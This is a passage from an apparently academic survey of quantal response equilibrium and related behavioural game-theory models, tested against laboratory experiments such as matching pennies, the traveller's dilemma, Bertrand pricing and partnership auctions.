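Kovach and Tserenjigmid report that a λ of 0.41 also matches play in attacker-defender games run by Holt and Palfrey. In one of these, Row chose Up 59% of the time although Down's expected payoff was 0.03 of a point higher. No logit QRE allows this, but the difference is so small that the violation could be due to chance. The agreement on 0.41 also means little unless a point was worth the same in both experiments.

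### Hiding a payoff from the analyst

In a 2013 working paper on voter turnout, Antonio Merlo and Palfrey proposed a different check, called concealed parameter recovery. The analyst treats one quantity that the experimenter controlled as unknown, estimates it from the subjects' play along with the other parameters, and compares the estimate with the true value.

Matching pennies shows how this works. Suppose that the analyst knows every payoff except X, and sees Up played 63.7% of the time and Left 36.6%. Column's payoffs do not contain X, so Column's choices give λ directly:

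ln(0.366/0.634) = λ(2 − 4 × 0.637), so λ ≈ 1.

Row's choices then give X:

ln(0.637/0.363) = (X + 3) × 0.366 − 2, so X ≈ 4.

If the true value is 4, the model has passed. The check fails if λ does not carry over from one player to the other. Suppose X is really 9 and Row's λ is half of Column's. Row then plays Up 70% of the time and Column plays Left 31% of the time, and an analyst who assumes a common λ estimates X as 6.2. Monotonicity allows these frequencies, and a separate λ for each player would fit them perfectly, so goodness of fit alone would not reveal the error.

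Merlo and Palfrey applied the method to laboratory elections where experimenters had set each subject's cost of voting. They treated these costs as unknown and estimated them with QRE under four models of why people vote: to influence the result, out of altruism, to express a view, and out of ethical duty. All except the ethical model recovered the actual costs reasonably well.

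## Do the models predict how play changes when payoffs or rules change?

In several experiments, economists changed one number in a game and left the rest alone. The Nash prediction often stays the same or is too vague to test, while a noisy best responder with a fixed response function should play differently. In some of these games the regularity axioms alone determine which way play shifts, and in others the direction depends on a formula such as logit.

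### Matching pennies with one payoff changed

Ochs tested three versions of matching pennies, in which Row earned 1, 4 or 9 times as much for winning with Up as for winning with Down. In the 4-times version, whose data Bland and Turocy refitted, Row players chose Up more than half the time in each of the first three blocks of periods. Nash equilibrium predicts that they choose it half the time.

The effect is much larger in Goeree and Holt's 2001 games, which subjects played only once. The table gives the Nash mixtures for the two games to which Kovach and Tserenjigmid fitted their focal model. It also includes a third game, in which Row earned the usual 80 cents for winning with Up.

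| Row's payoff for Up against Left | Up, Nash | Up, observed | Left, Nash | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| $3.20 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

Nash equilibrium predicts Column's play fairly well and Row's play very badly. Any regular response function that stays fixed across the games predicts the direction of both players' reactions, because that direction follows from the axioms by the own-payoff theorem.

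The size of the reaction is harder to explain. At the observed frequencies in the $3.20 game, Up was worth 11 cents more than Down to Row, who chose it 96% of the time. Right was worth 37 cents more than Left to Column, who chose it only 84% of the time. In the 44-cent game, the better action was worth 5 cents more to Row and 34 cents more to Column, and Row again chose it more often than Column did. Each outcome is a regular QRE, but neither logit with one λ for both players nor Friedman and Mauersberger's symmetric QRE can produce either outcome.

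The axioms do not predict what happens when all payoffs are multiplied by the same number. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found little support in matching pennies for logit's prediction about such scaling. Evidence from the centipede game fits logit better. Goeree and colleagues note that with ordinary stakes, fewer than 10% of first movers seize the pot at once, although they do so in every Nash equilibrium. When the possible payoffs reached thousands of dollars, players seized the pot more readily, though most first movers still did not seize it at once. Logit with a fixed λ predicts this kind of shift, whereas the power rule predicts no change.

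### The traveller's dilemma with a changed penalty

Monica Capra, Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Holt tested the traveller's dilemma in 1999. Claims could range from 80 to 200 cents, and the higher claimant paid the lower one a bonus R. This bonus varied between groups from 5 to 80 cents. Subjects met a new partner in each round.

Claiming one cent less than the other player costs a cent and wins R, so for every R above 1 the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 80. The table compares this prediction with average claims in the last five rounds and with the logit equilibrium for λ = 0.12 (payoffs in cents).

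| R | Nash | Observed | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 195 | 183 |
| 10 | 80 | 186 | 174 |
| 20 | 80 | 119 | 149 |
| 25 | 80 | 138 | 133 |
| 50 | 80 | 85 | 95 |
| 80 | 80 | 81 | 88 |

One value of λ comes within 12 cents of the observed average in five of the six groups. It misses by 30 cents at R = 20, where claims were lower than at R = 25, a reversal that no model with a common response function explains. The economists estimated λ from these same data, so the fall in claims from near the maximum to near the minimum as R rose is more telling than the fit. Goeree and Holt found the same contrast in 2001 among subjects who played once and could claim between 180 and 300 cents. Nearly 80% claimed 300 when R was 5, and nearly 80% claimed 180 when R was 180.

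If only two claims were possible, the axioms would be enough to predict the direction in which play changes. Whatever the opponent does, a larger R lowers the payoff of the high claim and raises that of the low one. By responsiveness, the high claim becomes less likely at every belief, so its highest and lowest equilibrium frequencies both fall. With 121 possible claims, a larger R changes nearly all the payoffs at once, and responsiveness does not determine how a player reacts to that.

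Control costs do give an answer, whatever the shape of the cost function. Treat claims as continuous, and let G(x) be the probability that a claim is below x and g(x) its density. Raising a claim by a cent earns another cent if the opponent has claimed more, but loses 2R if it takes the claim from just below the opponent's to just above it. So

π′(x) = 1 − G(x) − 2R g(x).

With a separable control cost f, the first-order condition says that π(x) − f′(g(x)) is the same for every claim. Differentiating gives f″(g) g′(x) = π′(x), and dividing by g gives the rate at which the density changes from one quantile to the next:

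dg/dG = [1 − G − 2R g] / [g f″(g)].

For logit, the denominator is 1/λ. At any quantile where the low-R and high-R densities are equal, the right-hand side is smaller for the high R. The high-R density can therefore cross the low-R density only once, from above to below. It must cross somewhere because both distributions cover the same 120-cent range. With the larger penalty, claims are denser at the bottom of the range and sparser at the top, and every quantile in between is lower.

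### Coordination with a changed cost of effort

In a minimum-effort game, two players choose how hard to work, and output depends on the lower effort. In an experiment published in 2005, Goeree and Holt let each player choose an effort from 110 to 170. Each player earned, in cents, the lower of the two efforts minus k times their own effort, where k was 0.25 in some sessions and 0.75 in others.

For any effort cost k between 0 and 1, every outcome in which both players choose the same effort is a Nash equilibrium, because working harder than the partner wastes k per unit and working less loses 1 − k per unit. The Nash equilibria are therefore the same at either cost, so Nash equilibrium predicts no change in effort.

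k matters to a player who is unsure of the partner's effort. One more unit of effort benefits the player only if the partner is working harder, so it is worth making only if the probability of that exceeds k. The table gives average efforts in the later rounds and the equilibria of two single-parameter models.

| k | Observed | Logit, λ = 0.135 | Logarithmic control cost, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
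| 0.25 | 159 | 154 | 155 |
| 0.75 | 126 | 126 | 125 |

Here the axioms do not determine whether a higher k raises or lowers effort, even with only two effort levels. A higher k lowers the payoffs of both efforts, and lowers the higher effort's payoff more, but responsiveness covers only cases in which one payoff changes or the two move in opposite directions. An additional assumption is needed, but it can be weak. With two efforts, any response function that depends on payoff differences predicts less effort, and so does the power rule. With many efforts, the quantile argument from the traveller's dilemma applies again, because π′(x) is now 1 − G(x) − k, which falls as k rises.

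Models based on payoff differences make another prediction here that needs no estimate of λ or c. If effort is counted downwards from the top of the range, so that 170 becomes 110, the payoffs of the game with k = 0.25 become those of the game with k = 0.75, apart from a constant. If the errors are interchangeable or the control cost treats all actions alike, play in one game should mirror play in the other, and the two average efforts should add up to 280. The observed averages add up to 285.

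### More sellers, higher or lower prices

In the experiments so far, the common formulas predict the same direction of change in play. Their predictions differ for Bertrand competition, in which sellers of identical goods set prices and the cheapest seller gets the customer. The Nash price equals cost whenever there are two or more sellers.

Bayer, Dong and Wu (2019), in *The impact of the number of sellers on quantal response equilibrium predictions*, compared the two main QRE formulas and found that adding sellers lowers the average posted price under the power rule but can raise it under logit. Wu (2013), in *Essays on Pricing and Learning in Bertrand Markets*, simulated the case in which goods cost nothing to make, prices run from 0 to 100, and the noise parameter (the power rule's r or logit's λ) is 0.15.

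| Sellers | Average price, power rule | Average price, logit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.2 | 37.8 |
| 5 | 33.6 | 42.5 |

To see why, suppose the other sellers choose prices uniformly at random. With n sellers, a price of p then earns p(1 − p/100)^(n−1) on average. The table compares prices of 50 and 90.

| | 2 sellers | 5 sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff of 50 | 25 | 3.1 |
| Expected payoff of 90 | 9 | 0.009 |
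| Odds of choosing 50 over 90, logit | 11 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Odds of choosing 50 over 90, power rule | 1.2 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |

Extra sellers shrink both payoffs, and the difference between them, towards zero, so a logit seller loses most of the reason to avoid 90. The ratio of the payoffs grows from about 3 to about 350, so a power-rule seller avoids 90 more strongly. In Wu's logit equilibria, extra sellers shift probability from the middle of the price range to both ends, and enough moves to the top to raise the average price.

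The same holds for any fixed control cost that treats all prices alike, and for any fixed distribution of interchangeable errors with a positive density. As the number of sellers grows, the expected payoff of every price approaches zero, so sellers' choices approach a uniform distribution over prices and the average posted price approaches 50. The buyer pays the lowest posted price, which can fall even while the average rises.

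For the power rule, Michael Baye and John Morgan solved the game exactly in 2004. The density of a price is proportional to [p(1 − G(p))^(n−1)]^r, and collecting the terms in G on one side and integrating gives

G(p) = 1 − [1 − (p/v)^(1+r)]^(1/(1−(n−1)r)),

where v is the highest price that buyers accept. More sellers raise G at every price, so prices fall. The solution holds for r below 1/(n − 1), and as r approaches that limit all prices collapse to the Nash price.

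Neither simulation establishes how people play. *Price competition and market concentration* (Dufwenberg and Gneezy, 2000) reports a suitable experiment. In each session, twelve students chose numbers from 2 to 100 and were randomly matched in groups of two, three or four, depending on the treatment. The player with the lowest number in a group won that many points, and the others earned nothing. The Nash choice is 2 in every treatment. The table gives the results of the tenth and last round for the two sessions of each treatment.

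| Group size | Average number chosen | Average winning number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.6 and 49.3 | 37.8 and 36 |
| 3 | 17.9 and 12.3 | 5.3 and 3.2 |
| 4 | 13.9 and 20.5 | 2 and 2.4 |

Prices fell with more sellers, as the power rule predicts. With r = 0.45, Baye and Morgan's formula gives an average of 46 for two sellers and 17.5 for three, close to the data. For four sellers this r is above the limit of 1/3, and winning numbers were at or near the Nash level, although some students kept choosing high numbers. Logit does much worse. It needs a λ near zero to put the average close to 50 with two sellers, and that λ also keeps the average with three sellers close to 50.

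Dufwenberg and Gneezy did not fit either formula, and the match is limited. First-round numbers did not differ detectably between these group sizes, so the gap emerged only with experience. In some sessions subjects also appear to have chosen 100 to invite others to raise their prices, which a one-shot model leaves out. Dufwenberg and Gneezy suggest an explanation without payoff-dependent errors. If a player faces one rival who has a 5% chance of irrationally choosing 100, it is worth gambling on 99, which earns 4.95 on average against 1.05 for choosing 2. With two such rivals, both would have to choose 100 for the gamble to succeed, so 2 is the better choice.

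Wu's data on experienced sellers also favour the power rule, within a different kind of model. In an experiment with 120 participants, pairs of sellers with a cost of 30 saw all the prices in their session after each round. The average price fell from 59.8 in the first round to 40.5 in the fifteenth. A QRE predicts no trend, and it fitted these prices poorly. A learning model, in which sellers respond noisily to payoffs assessed from past rounds, fitted much better, and it fitted better with the power rule than with logit.

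In Cournot markets, firms choose quantities, and they tend to collude more when there are fewer of them. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* shows that quantal response equilibrium (QRE) can explain this tendency by the change in incentives alone. In its experiments, which varied the number of firms while keeping the incentives to collude constant, the number of firms had no direct effect on average output or profit.

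### Two auctions that Nash equilibrium cannot tell apart

In the next experiment the rule of the game changes, and payoff monotonicity is enough to predict the effect. Two people who own an object together want to dissolve their partnership. Each submits a bid, and the higher bidder gets the object and pays the other the winning bid in a winner-bid auction or the losing bid in a loser-bid auction. Ties go to the person who values the object more.

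Suppose the object is worth 200 to one owner and 240 to the other, and each knows both values. The low-value owner is indifferent between buying and selling at 100, and the high-value owner at 120. *Empirical bias of extreme-price auctions* (2019) analyses the equilibria of both auctions. In every Nash equilibrium of either auction, the high-value owner gets the object and pays an amount from 100 to 120, and any amount in that range is possible. Nash equilibrium therefore predicts the same set of outcomes for both auctions.

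Payoff monotonicity rules out many of these equilibria. Suppose a winner-bid auction has settled at 115, so that the high-value owner earns 125. Bidding 114 would save the high-value owner 1 if that bid still won, but would leave them with only 115 if the other owner bid 115. This risk deters the lower bid only if the low-value owner bids exactly 115 at least one time in eleven. For the low-value owner, every bid from 100 to 114 is at least as good as 115, because bidding 115 risks winning the object at a worse price. A payoff-monotone player must use each of those 15 bids at least as often as 115, so the probability of 115 is at most 1/16. That is too low to deter the high-value owner from bidding 114, so no payoff-monotone play can come close to this equilibrium.

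*Empirical bias and efficiency of alpha-auctions* (Brown and Velez, 2019) proves a stronger result. If enough possible bids lie outside the Nash range, payoff-monotone play in the winner-bid auction can approach only equilibria with payments in roughly the lowest third of the range, which favours the high-value owner. In the loser-bid auction, it can approach only equilibria with payments in the highest third, which favours the low-value owner. An auction in which the winner pays the average of the two bids does not have this bias, because every payment in the range remains possible.

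The experiment tested this with 246 undergraduates in 12 sessions of 40 rounds. Subjects met random partners, and chance decided in each round who had the higher value. An owner can guarantee half of what the object is worth to them by bidding that amount, which is 100 or 120 in the example. The table shows earnings above this guarantee, divided by the difference between the two amounts, so the owners' earnings add up to 1 if the object goes to the one who values it more.

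| Auction | High-value owner | Low-value owner | Object went to high-value owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-bid | 0.41 | 0.12 | 76% |
| Average-bid | 0.22 | 0.22 | 72% |
| Loser-bid | −0.03 | 0.34 | 66% |

Earnings differed in the predicted direction in every session of the winner-bid and loser-bid auctions. Of the 164 subjects in those two auctions, 134 earned more in the role their auction favours. When the object went to the high-value owner, the favoured side took 83% of the surplus in the winner-bid auction and 88% in the loser-bid.

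The result supports monotone structural QRE, control costs and regular QRE equally, because all of them imply payoff monotonicity. It does not distinguish them from theories that rule out weakly dominated actions, which predict the same directions with the whole surplus going to the favoured owner. Brown and Velez argue that those theories do poorly in other games, where subjects keep playing dominated actions. Subjects also did not reach an equilibrium. The object went to the wrong person in about a quarter to a third of the rounds, and average bids in the loser-bid auction were above the Nash range.

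### Where better actions are not more frequent

The prediction for these auctions assumes that players choose bids with higher expected payoffs more often. Brown and Velez could check this only loosely, because with as many as 451 possible bids there are over 100,000 pairs to compare, far more than any realistic experiment could test. They found a clear overall association between a bid's expected payoff and how often players chose it. For instance, high-value owners in the winner-bid auction picked one of the top 5% of bids by expected payoff about 45% of the time.

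They also found systematic departures. They estimated that a bid divisible by 10 was about 12 times as likely as a bid with the same expected payoff that was not divisible by 5. A player who favors round numbers will bid 110 more often than 109 even when 109 has a slightly higher expected payoff. Payoff-monotone models don't allow this, although it is easy to see why it happens when a point is worth a fraction of a cent on average.

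Weak dominance gives a sharper test because it ranks two actions without any estimate of how the opponents play. A payoff-monotone player must choose the dominating action at least as often as the dominated one. Velez and Brown report violations of this condition in two well-known experiments, one on second-price auctions and one on the pivotal mechanism.

James Andreoni and colleagues ran the auctions and published the results in 2007. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's own value weakly dominates every other bid. Four bidders competed for each object, knowing only their own value in one condition and everybody's values in the other. The same sets of values appeared in both conditions. Velez and Brown recomputed the results in *Empirical strategy-proofness* (2019) from the 1,200 bids made under each condition.

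| | Own value known | All values known |
|---|---|---|
| Bids equal to value | 68% | 51% |
| Price equal to the second-highest value | 67% | 37% |
| Average price | 56.3 | 60.7 |
| Average second-highest value | 56.5 | 56.5 |

When bidders knew all the values, those who were going to lose bid above their own value, which made the winner pay more. Andreoni and colleagues attributed this to spite. Suppose a bidder with a value of 40 knows that the highest value is 90. Bidding 80 hurts the winner and loses the bidder nothing as long as the winner bids 90. But 80 is weakly dominated by 60, which is weakly dominated by 40, because a higher bid carries more risk of winning at a loss. A payoff-monotone bidder must therefore choose 80 no more often than 60, and 60 no more often than 40, whereas a spiteful bidder has good reason to choose 80 most often.

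Payoff monotonicity still helps to explain why the two conditions differ. Truthful bidding is an equilibrium in both, and theories that exclude dominated actions predict it in both. Velez and Brown show that payoff-monotone play can approach equilibria with inflated prices when bidders know all the values, since overbidding then costs almost nothing. A bidder who knows only their own value risks winning at a loss by overbidding, because the highest rival bid may fall between that value and their own bid. They prove that near an equilibrium this risk is enough to bring the price back to the second-highest value. In the last ten rounds, the price differed from that value by 1.0% on average when bidders knew only their own values and by 15.1% when they knew them all. The theory predicts that inflated prices can last when bidders know all the values, but it does not predict the size of the gap.

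Timothy Cason and colleagues studied the pivotal mechanism in 2006. People report how much they value a public project, and the group goes ahead if the reports add up to enough. Anybody whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the loss this causes the others. As in the second-price auction, reporting one's true value weakly dominates any other report, but many false reports earn just as much given what others report. Cason and colleagues compared the pivotal mechanism with one in which truthful reporting is also dominant but which has no bad equilibria, and subjects did better under the second mechanism.

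These violations count against monotone structural QRE, control costs and regular QRE alike. A model with unrestricted payoff errors could reproduce them, but it can reproduce any play in a single game. Velez and Brown name framing, rounding and concern for other people's earnings as likely causes. If an economist adds spite to the payoffs, a spiteful bidder may turn out to be payoff monotone, but the model then has another parameter to estimate. Framing is harder to deal with. Velez and Brown cite an experiment by Takehito Masuda and colleagues in which truthful bids in a second-price auction rose from 20% to 47% when subjects received advice that truthful bidding was a dominant strategy. The advice changed no payoffs, so a model with a fixed response function and correct beliefs predicts no change in play.

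The predictions about auctions do not break down under small violations of monotonicity. Velez and Brown report that their results on second-price auctions also hold under a looser version of monotonicity, which requires the better action to be played at least m times as often as the worse one, for any m above zero. For the partnership auctions, the set of equilibria that play can approach changes continuously with m, so the bias shrinks gradually as the violations become larger.

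## How well do the models fit many games at once, and do rivals do better?

The experiments described so far each used one kind of game, often chosen because Nash equilibrium predicts behavior poorly in it. A model that beats Nash equilibrium there may still do worse than other alternatives over a wider set of games. Nearly all the comparisons that could settle this tested these models only in their logit form. They therefore test structural QRE with extreme-value errors and the entropy control cost, which gives the same probabilities, but provide little evidence about other error distributions, other costs, or regular QRE in general.

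### Twelve games with one parameter per model

Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, ran twelve two-by-two games in which the only equilibrium is mixed. Subjects played in groups of eight, four in each role, for 200 rounds against randomly changing opponents. Six constant-sum games had twelve groups each and six other games had six, which makes 108 groups in all. Since no theory explains how λ should depend on the game, Selten and Chmura gave logit QRE one λ for all twelve. They compared it with Nash equilibrium and three other concepts:

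- In action-sampling equilibrium, a player remembers seven of the opponents' choices and best responds to that sample.
- In payoff-sampling equilibrium, a player tries each action six times and picks the one with the higher total payoff.
- In impulse balance equilibrium, a player who could have earned more with the other action feels an impulse towards it, as strong as the payoff missed. The impulses in the two directions must balance on average. Losses count double, measured from the payoff that the player could have guaranteed with a single action.

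Impulse balance can be solved by hand for the asymmetric matching pennies game at X = 9. Row forgoes 10 by playing Down against Left and 2 by playing Up against Right, so balance requires 10(1 − q)p = 2q(1 − p). Column forgoes 2 by either mistake, so p = 1 − q and q/(1 − q) = √5. Neither player can guarantee more than −1, the lowest payoff, so there are no losses to count double. The table compares the concepts in this game.

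| Concept | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 17% |
| Logit QRE, λ = 1 | 76% | 26% |
| Action sampling, seven observations | 61% | 27% |
| Payoff sampling, six trials of each action | 61% | 22% |
| Impulse balance | 69% | 31% |

The rivals all predict an own-payoff effect, and their predictions lie inside the rectangle that regular QRE allows. So data from one such game can't show which concept is right unless λ is already known from elsewhere.

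Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance first, then payoff sampling, action sampling, logit QRE and Nash equilibrium, though the first two did not differ significantly. Their calculations contained errors. For example, they report that in the first game, under logit QRE, player 1 answers the opponent's Nash mixture by playing Up 29% of the time. But a player facing that mixture is indifferent, so the logit rule gives 50% for every λ.

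Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games: Comment*, reanalysed the data, corrected errors, and found that Nash equilibrium clearly fits worst while the other four concepts fit about equally well. They suspected that impulse balance did well in other data because it counts losses twice. When they added loss aversion to the other three non-Nash concepts and applied them to earlier experiments, those concepts then fit better than impulse balance.

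Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games: Reply*, accepted the corrections but not the conclusion of a tie. In their new tests, which count differences at significance levels up to 10%, both sampling concepts beat logit QRE over all the games, and impulse balance beat it in the games that were not constant-sum. No comparison with the three rivals favoured logit QRE. When they added loss aversion to the twelve-game data, the two sampling concepts and Nash equilibrium fit worse, while logit QRE fit better in one half of the games and worse in the other.

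The remaining differences in fit among the four concepts are small compared with the gap between all four and Nash equilibrium, so their ranking is a weak reason to prefer any of them. A more serious problem for the parametric concepts is that their estimates vary widely across the data sets in the exchange, from 0 to 3.62 for λ and from 1 to 12 for the sample size in action sampling. Selten and colleagues conclude that such concepts organise data after the fact, whereas a concept without parameters predicts in advance. Impulse balance has that advantage only if one accepts a loss weight of exactly two, which they justify by argument rather than estimation.

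### A correlated version of QRE

*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) applies a new concept to the same human games. The concept relaxes correlated equilibrium, in which an imaginary mediator draws a pair of actions and privately recommends one to each player, and neither player gains by disobeying. The new concept allows players to gain up to a fixed amount, called the slack, by disobeying. Many joint distributions of play usually meet this condition, and the concept selects the most random one. With no slack, it coincides with Nash equilibrium in all twelve games.

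The table gives each model's average misfit when it is fitted separately to every game. Misfit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood lost per pair of choices by using the model's probabilities instead of the observed frequencies. Zero is a perfect fit.

| Model | Parameters per game | Average misfit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0.0847 |
| Logit QRE | 1 | 0.0093 |
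| Correlated QRE, one slack | 1 | 0.0072 |
| Correlated QRE, one slack per player | 2 | 0.0057 |
| Correlated QRE, one slack per action | 4 | 0.0040 |

Logit QRE removes about nine-tenths of Nash equilibrium's misfit with one parameter. Zhao and colleagues emphasise the version in the last row, but it has four slacks, while a two-by-two game has four joint outcomes and so only three independent frequencies. Even so, it fits worse than logit in three games, and in one of them its misfit is 0.0261 against logit's 0.0002. Of the two one-parameter models, correlated QRE fits better in six games and logit in five, with one tie.

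It is also unclear what would correlate the players' choices. Nobody in the experiment sent signals and opponents changed at random, so the most likely source is that players in the same group gradually changed their habits together over 200 rounds. Correlated QRE has no response function and belongs to none of the three families.

The same data contain evidence against a fixed λ. The twelve games form six pairs, and as in Goeree and Louis's experiment, the games in each pair differ only by constants that leave payoff differences unchanged. Any fixed response function based on those differences therefore predicts the same play in both games. In the first pair, Nash equilibrium's misfit is 0.19 in one game and 0.43 in the other, so people did not play them alike. Payoff sampling can accommodate a difference because the added constants make a total over six trials noisier, and impulse balance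 can because the constants can change how large a loss is compared with a gain.

### Predicting games that the model has not seen

Comparing models on the same data used to fit them favors flexible models. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, avoided this by testing each model on games that were not used to fit it. They pooled 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games from ten earlier studies, converted the payoffs to expected cents, and randomly divided the games into ten parts. They fitted each model to nine parts, scored its predictions on the tenth, and rotated until every part had served as the test. They repeated this procedure ten times with new random divisions. Subjects had not played the games repeatedly, so they could not learn how opponents behaved.

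Logit QRE's main rivals here drop the assumption of correct beliefs. In a level-k model, level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players best respond to level 0, and level-2 players to level 1, both with occasional errors. In the cognitive hierarchy model, each player above level 0 best responds to a mixture of all the levels below. One parameter, τ, gives the average level.

In matching pennies at X = 9, with τ = 0.75, 47% of players are at level 0 and choose each action half the time. All Row players at higher levels choose Up. Column players at level 1 are indifferent because they expect Up half the time, and those at higher levels choose Right. Up is played 76% of the time and Left 41%, which is also inside the regular QRE rectangle, but wrong beliefs can move play outside it. With τ = 3, Row players at level 4 and above expect Left to be rare and switch to Down. Up is then played 62%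 of the time and Left only 10%. No monotone model with correct beliefs allows this, because at that frequency of Left, Down earns Row 0.8 and Up earns nothing.

Logit QRE and a related model called noisy introspection predicted significantly better than level-k and cognitive hierarchy in five of the data sets, but they predicted worse in several others and in the pooled data. Nash equilibrium with random errors did worse than every behavioural model in all but two data sets.

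The best performer from the earlier literature was the quantal level-k model, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson published in 1994. It combines the two ideas by having players reason to level 0, 1 or 2 and follow the logit rule instead of best responding. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated that 32% of players were at level 0, 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2. The model has five parameters, including a separate one for how precise level-2 players think level-1 players are.

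A version with two parameters, a single λ and an average level, predicted better still. Its players believe their opponents are a mixture of all lower levels, as in cognitive hierarchy. The model made the roughly 1,400 choices in each test part about 10¹¹⁰ times as probable as random choice would, a gain of about 20% per choice. Its advantage over the five-parameter version is about 0.3% per choice, so the reason to prefer it is as much its having fewer parameters as its accuracy.

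These results are evidence against using logit QRE to predict first play in unfamiliar games, where players have no experience from which to form correct beliefs. They are weaker evidence about settled play, as in the twelve games with 200 rounds. The contest also required one λ for all 142 games, and nobody could have entered regular QRE without choosing a response function.

In 2025, Jian-Qiao Zhu, Joshua Peterson, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Griffiths studied first play on a much larger scale, with over 90,000 choices in more than 2,400 computer-generated two-by-two games. A neural network trained on these choices predicted play more accurately than the leading behavioural theories. They then modified the network to make it interpretable, and found that how precisely people respond and how they reason about opponents both depend on the complexity of the payoff matrix.

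This finding applies beyond logit. In all three families, a fixed response function depends only on the player's expected payoffs, so it predicts the same choice frequencies for two games with the same expected payoffs, even if one is much harder to understand. One could let λ depend on measures of complexity and still predict play in new games, because λ would be calculated from the payoff matrix rather than refitted.

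### Joining quantal response to the cognitive hierarchy

Brian Rogers, Palfrey and Colin Camerer showed in 2009 that the two approaches are more closely related than they look. In their heterogeneous QRE, each player follows the logit rule with their own precision λ, drawn from a distribution that everyone knows. Players have correct beliefs about the average opponent, so this is still an equilibrium of regular response functions.

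Truncated QRE changes the beliefs, so that players imagine only opponents who are less precise than themselves. Suppose λ can only be 0, γ, 2γ, 3γ and so on. A player with λ = 0 chooses at random. A player with λ = γ believes that everyone else chooses at random, and responds to that belief by the logit rule. A player with λ = 2γ believes the others are a mixture of the first two types, in their true proportions. As γ grows, all players except those with λ = 0 approach best responses to their beliefs, and the model becomes the cognitive hierarchy.

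With γ = 1 and the same proportions as above, truncated QRE predicts Up 76% of the time and Left 44% at X = 9. The cognitive hierarchy, the limit of large γ, gives 76% and 41%. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer found that QRE, the two extensions and the cognitive hierarchy also fitted their own experimental games about equally well. Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that one reason for such ties is that players who stop reasoning early make many choices that look like payoff-dependent errors, so a model of limited reasoning may capture those errors without modelling them explicitly.

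The approaches differ more clearly in the centipede game, where the pot grows as play continues. In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had the same subjects play six centipede games under three methods. Under the direct method, subjects decided as the game unfolded. Under the reduced strategy method, they chose in advance the turn at which they would seize the pot, if any. Under the full strategy method, they specified a decision for every turn, including turns they could not reach given their own earlier choices. Standard game theory predicts the same outcomes under all three methods.

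The number of options matters in a model where some players choose at random. Suppose a player may have three turns. A level-0 player who decides turn by turn seizes the pot at the first turn with probability 1/2. The reduced method offers four options (first, second, third or never), so the probability falls to 1/4. The full method offers eight plans, half of which seize the pot at the first turn, so the probability is 1/2 again. A cognitive hierarchy with updated beliefs therefore predicts that the pot lasts longer under the reduced method than under the other two, and that play is the same under those two.

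In all six games, the reduced method differed from the others in the predicted direction, and in five of the six, play under the full and direct methods did not differ significantly. The pure hierarchy did not match the sizes of the effects, so Hu and colleagues also estimated a logit QRE that applies the rule at every decision, and a hierarchy of logit players. The logit hierarchy fitted best and accounted for the relative sizes of the effects.

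Logit QRE's predictions also depend on the number of options, as the matching pennies example with Up duplicated showed, so finding that this number affects play would not by itself have been evidence against the model. Again, the study tested no other error distribution or control cost.

### Noise in choices or noise in beliefs

The models that combine noise and limited reasoning do well partly because they allow beliefs to be wrong. Unlike QRE, Friedman's noisy belief equilibrium assumes that players best respond without error, but to beliefs that vary at random around the truth. In matching pennies and similar games, this model can produce exactly the same set of outcomes as regular QRE.

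In noisy belief equilibrium, scaling up all payoffs by the same factor leaves play unchanged because best responses stay the same, whereas logit predicts less noisy choices. Noisy belief equilibrium also rules out strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does, but subjects sometimes choose them.

Friedman and Ward's experiment with stated beliefs can separate the two kinds of noise. Its 164 students kept the same role throughout. Row earned X, which ranged from 1 to 80, for Up against Left, and every other winning payoff was 20. In the main treatment, 110 students first chose actions in 20 rounds. In each of the next 40 rounds, they stated the probability that a random opponent from the first stage had chosen a given action, then chose an action. Because the opponents' choices were already fixed, changes in a student's answers could not reflect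 guesses about how opponents were learning. Payoffs were chances of winning $10, which should make risk aversion irrelevant.

The response function did well for Column players, whose payoffs were the same in every game. When their stated belief moved one percentage point in favour of an action, the probability that they chose it rose by 0.4 to 1 percentage point. This held even at extreme beliefs, where the best response was clear, as responsiveness requires. Friedman and Ward also could not reject monotonicity for these players. Because each player had only two actions, these results support monotone structural QRE and control costs as much as they support regular QRE.

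Row players were harder to explain. In the 2019 version of the study, Friedman and Ward found ranges of beliefs in which Row players mostly chose the action with the lower expected payoff. In these ranges, the better action was more likely to pay nothing. They explain this by curved utility, meaning that players value each additional payoff point less than the one before.

Suppose X = 80 and Row expects Left 25% of the time. Up earns 80 × 0.25 = 20 on average and Down earns 20 × 0.75 = 15. But if Row values payoffs by their square roots, Up is worth 2.2 and Down 3.4, so Row prefers Down even though it earns less. This apparent violation of monotonicity occurs whenever Row expects Left between 20% and 33% of the time. Friedman and Ward estimated that most Row players had utility that curves this way, and that a reasonable amount of curvature accounts for most of the violations.

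The assumption of correct beliefs, which all three families share, failed. Students anticipated the direction in which opponents' play changed with X but not its level. Column players expected Row to choose Up overwhelmingly when X was high and Down overwhelmingly when it was low, but Row actually chose each action much closer to half the time. Row players' beliefs were only slightly wrong, erring towards one half.

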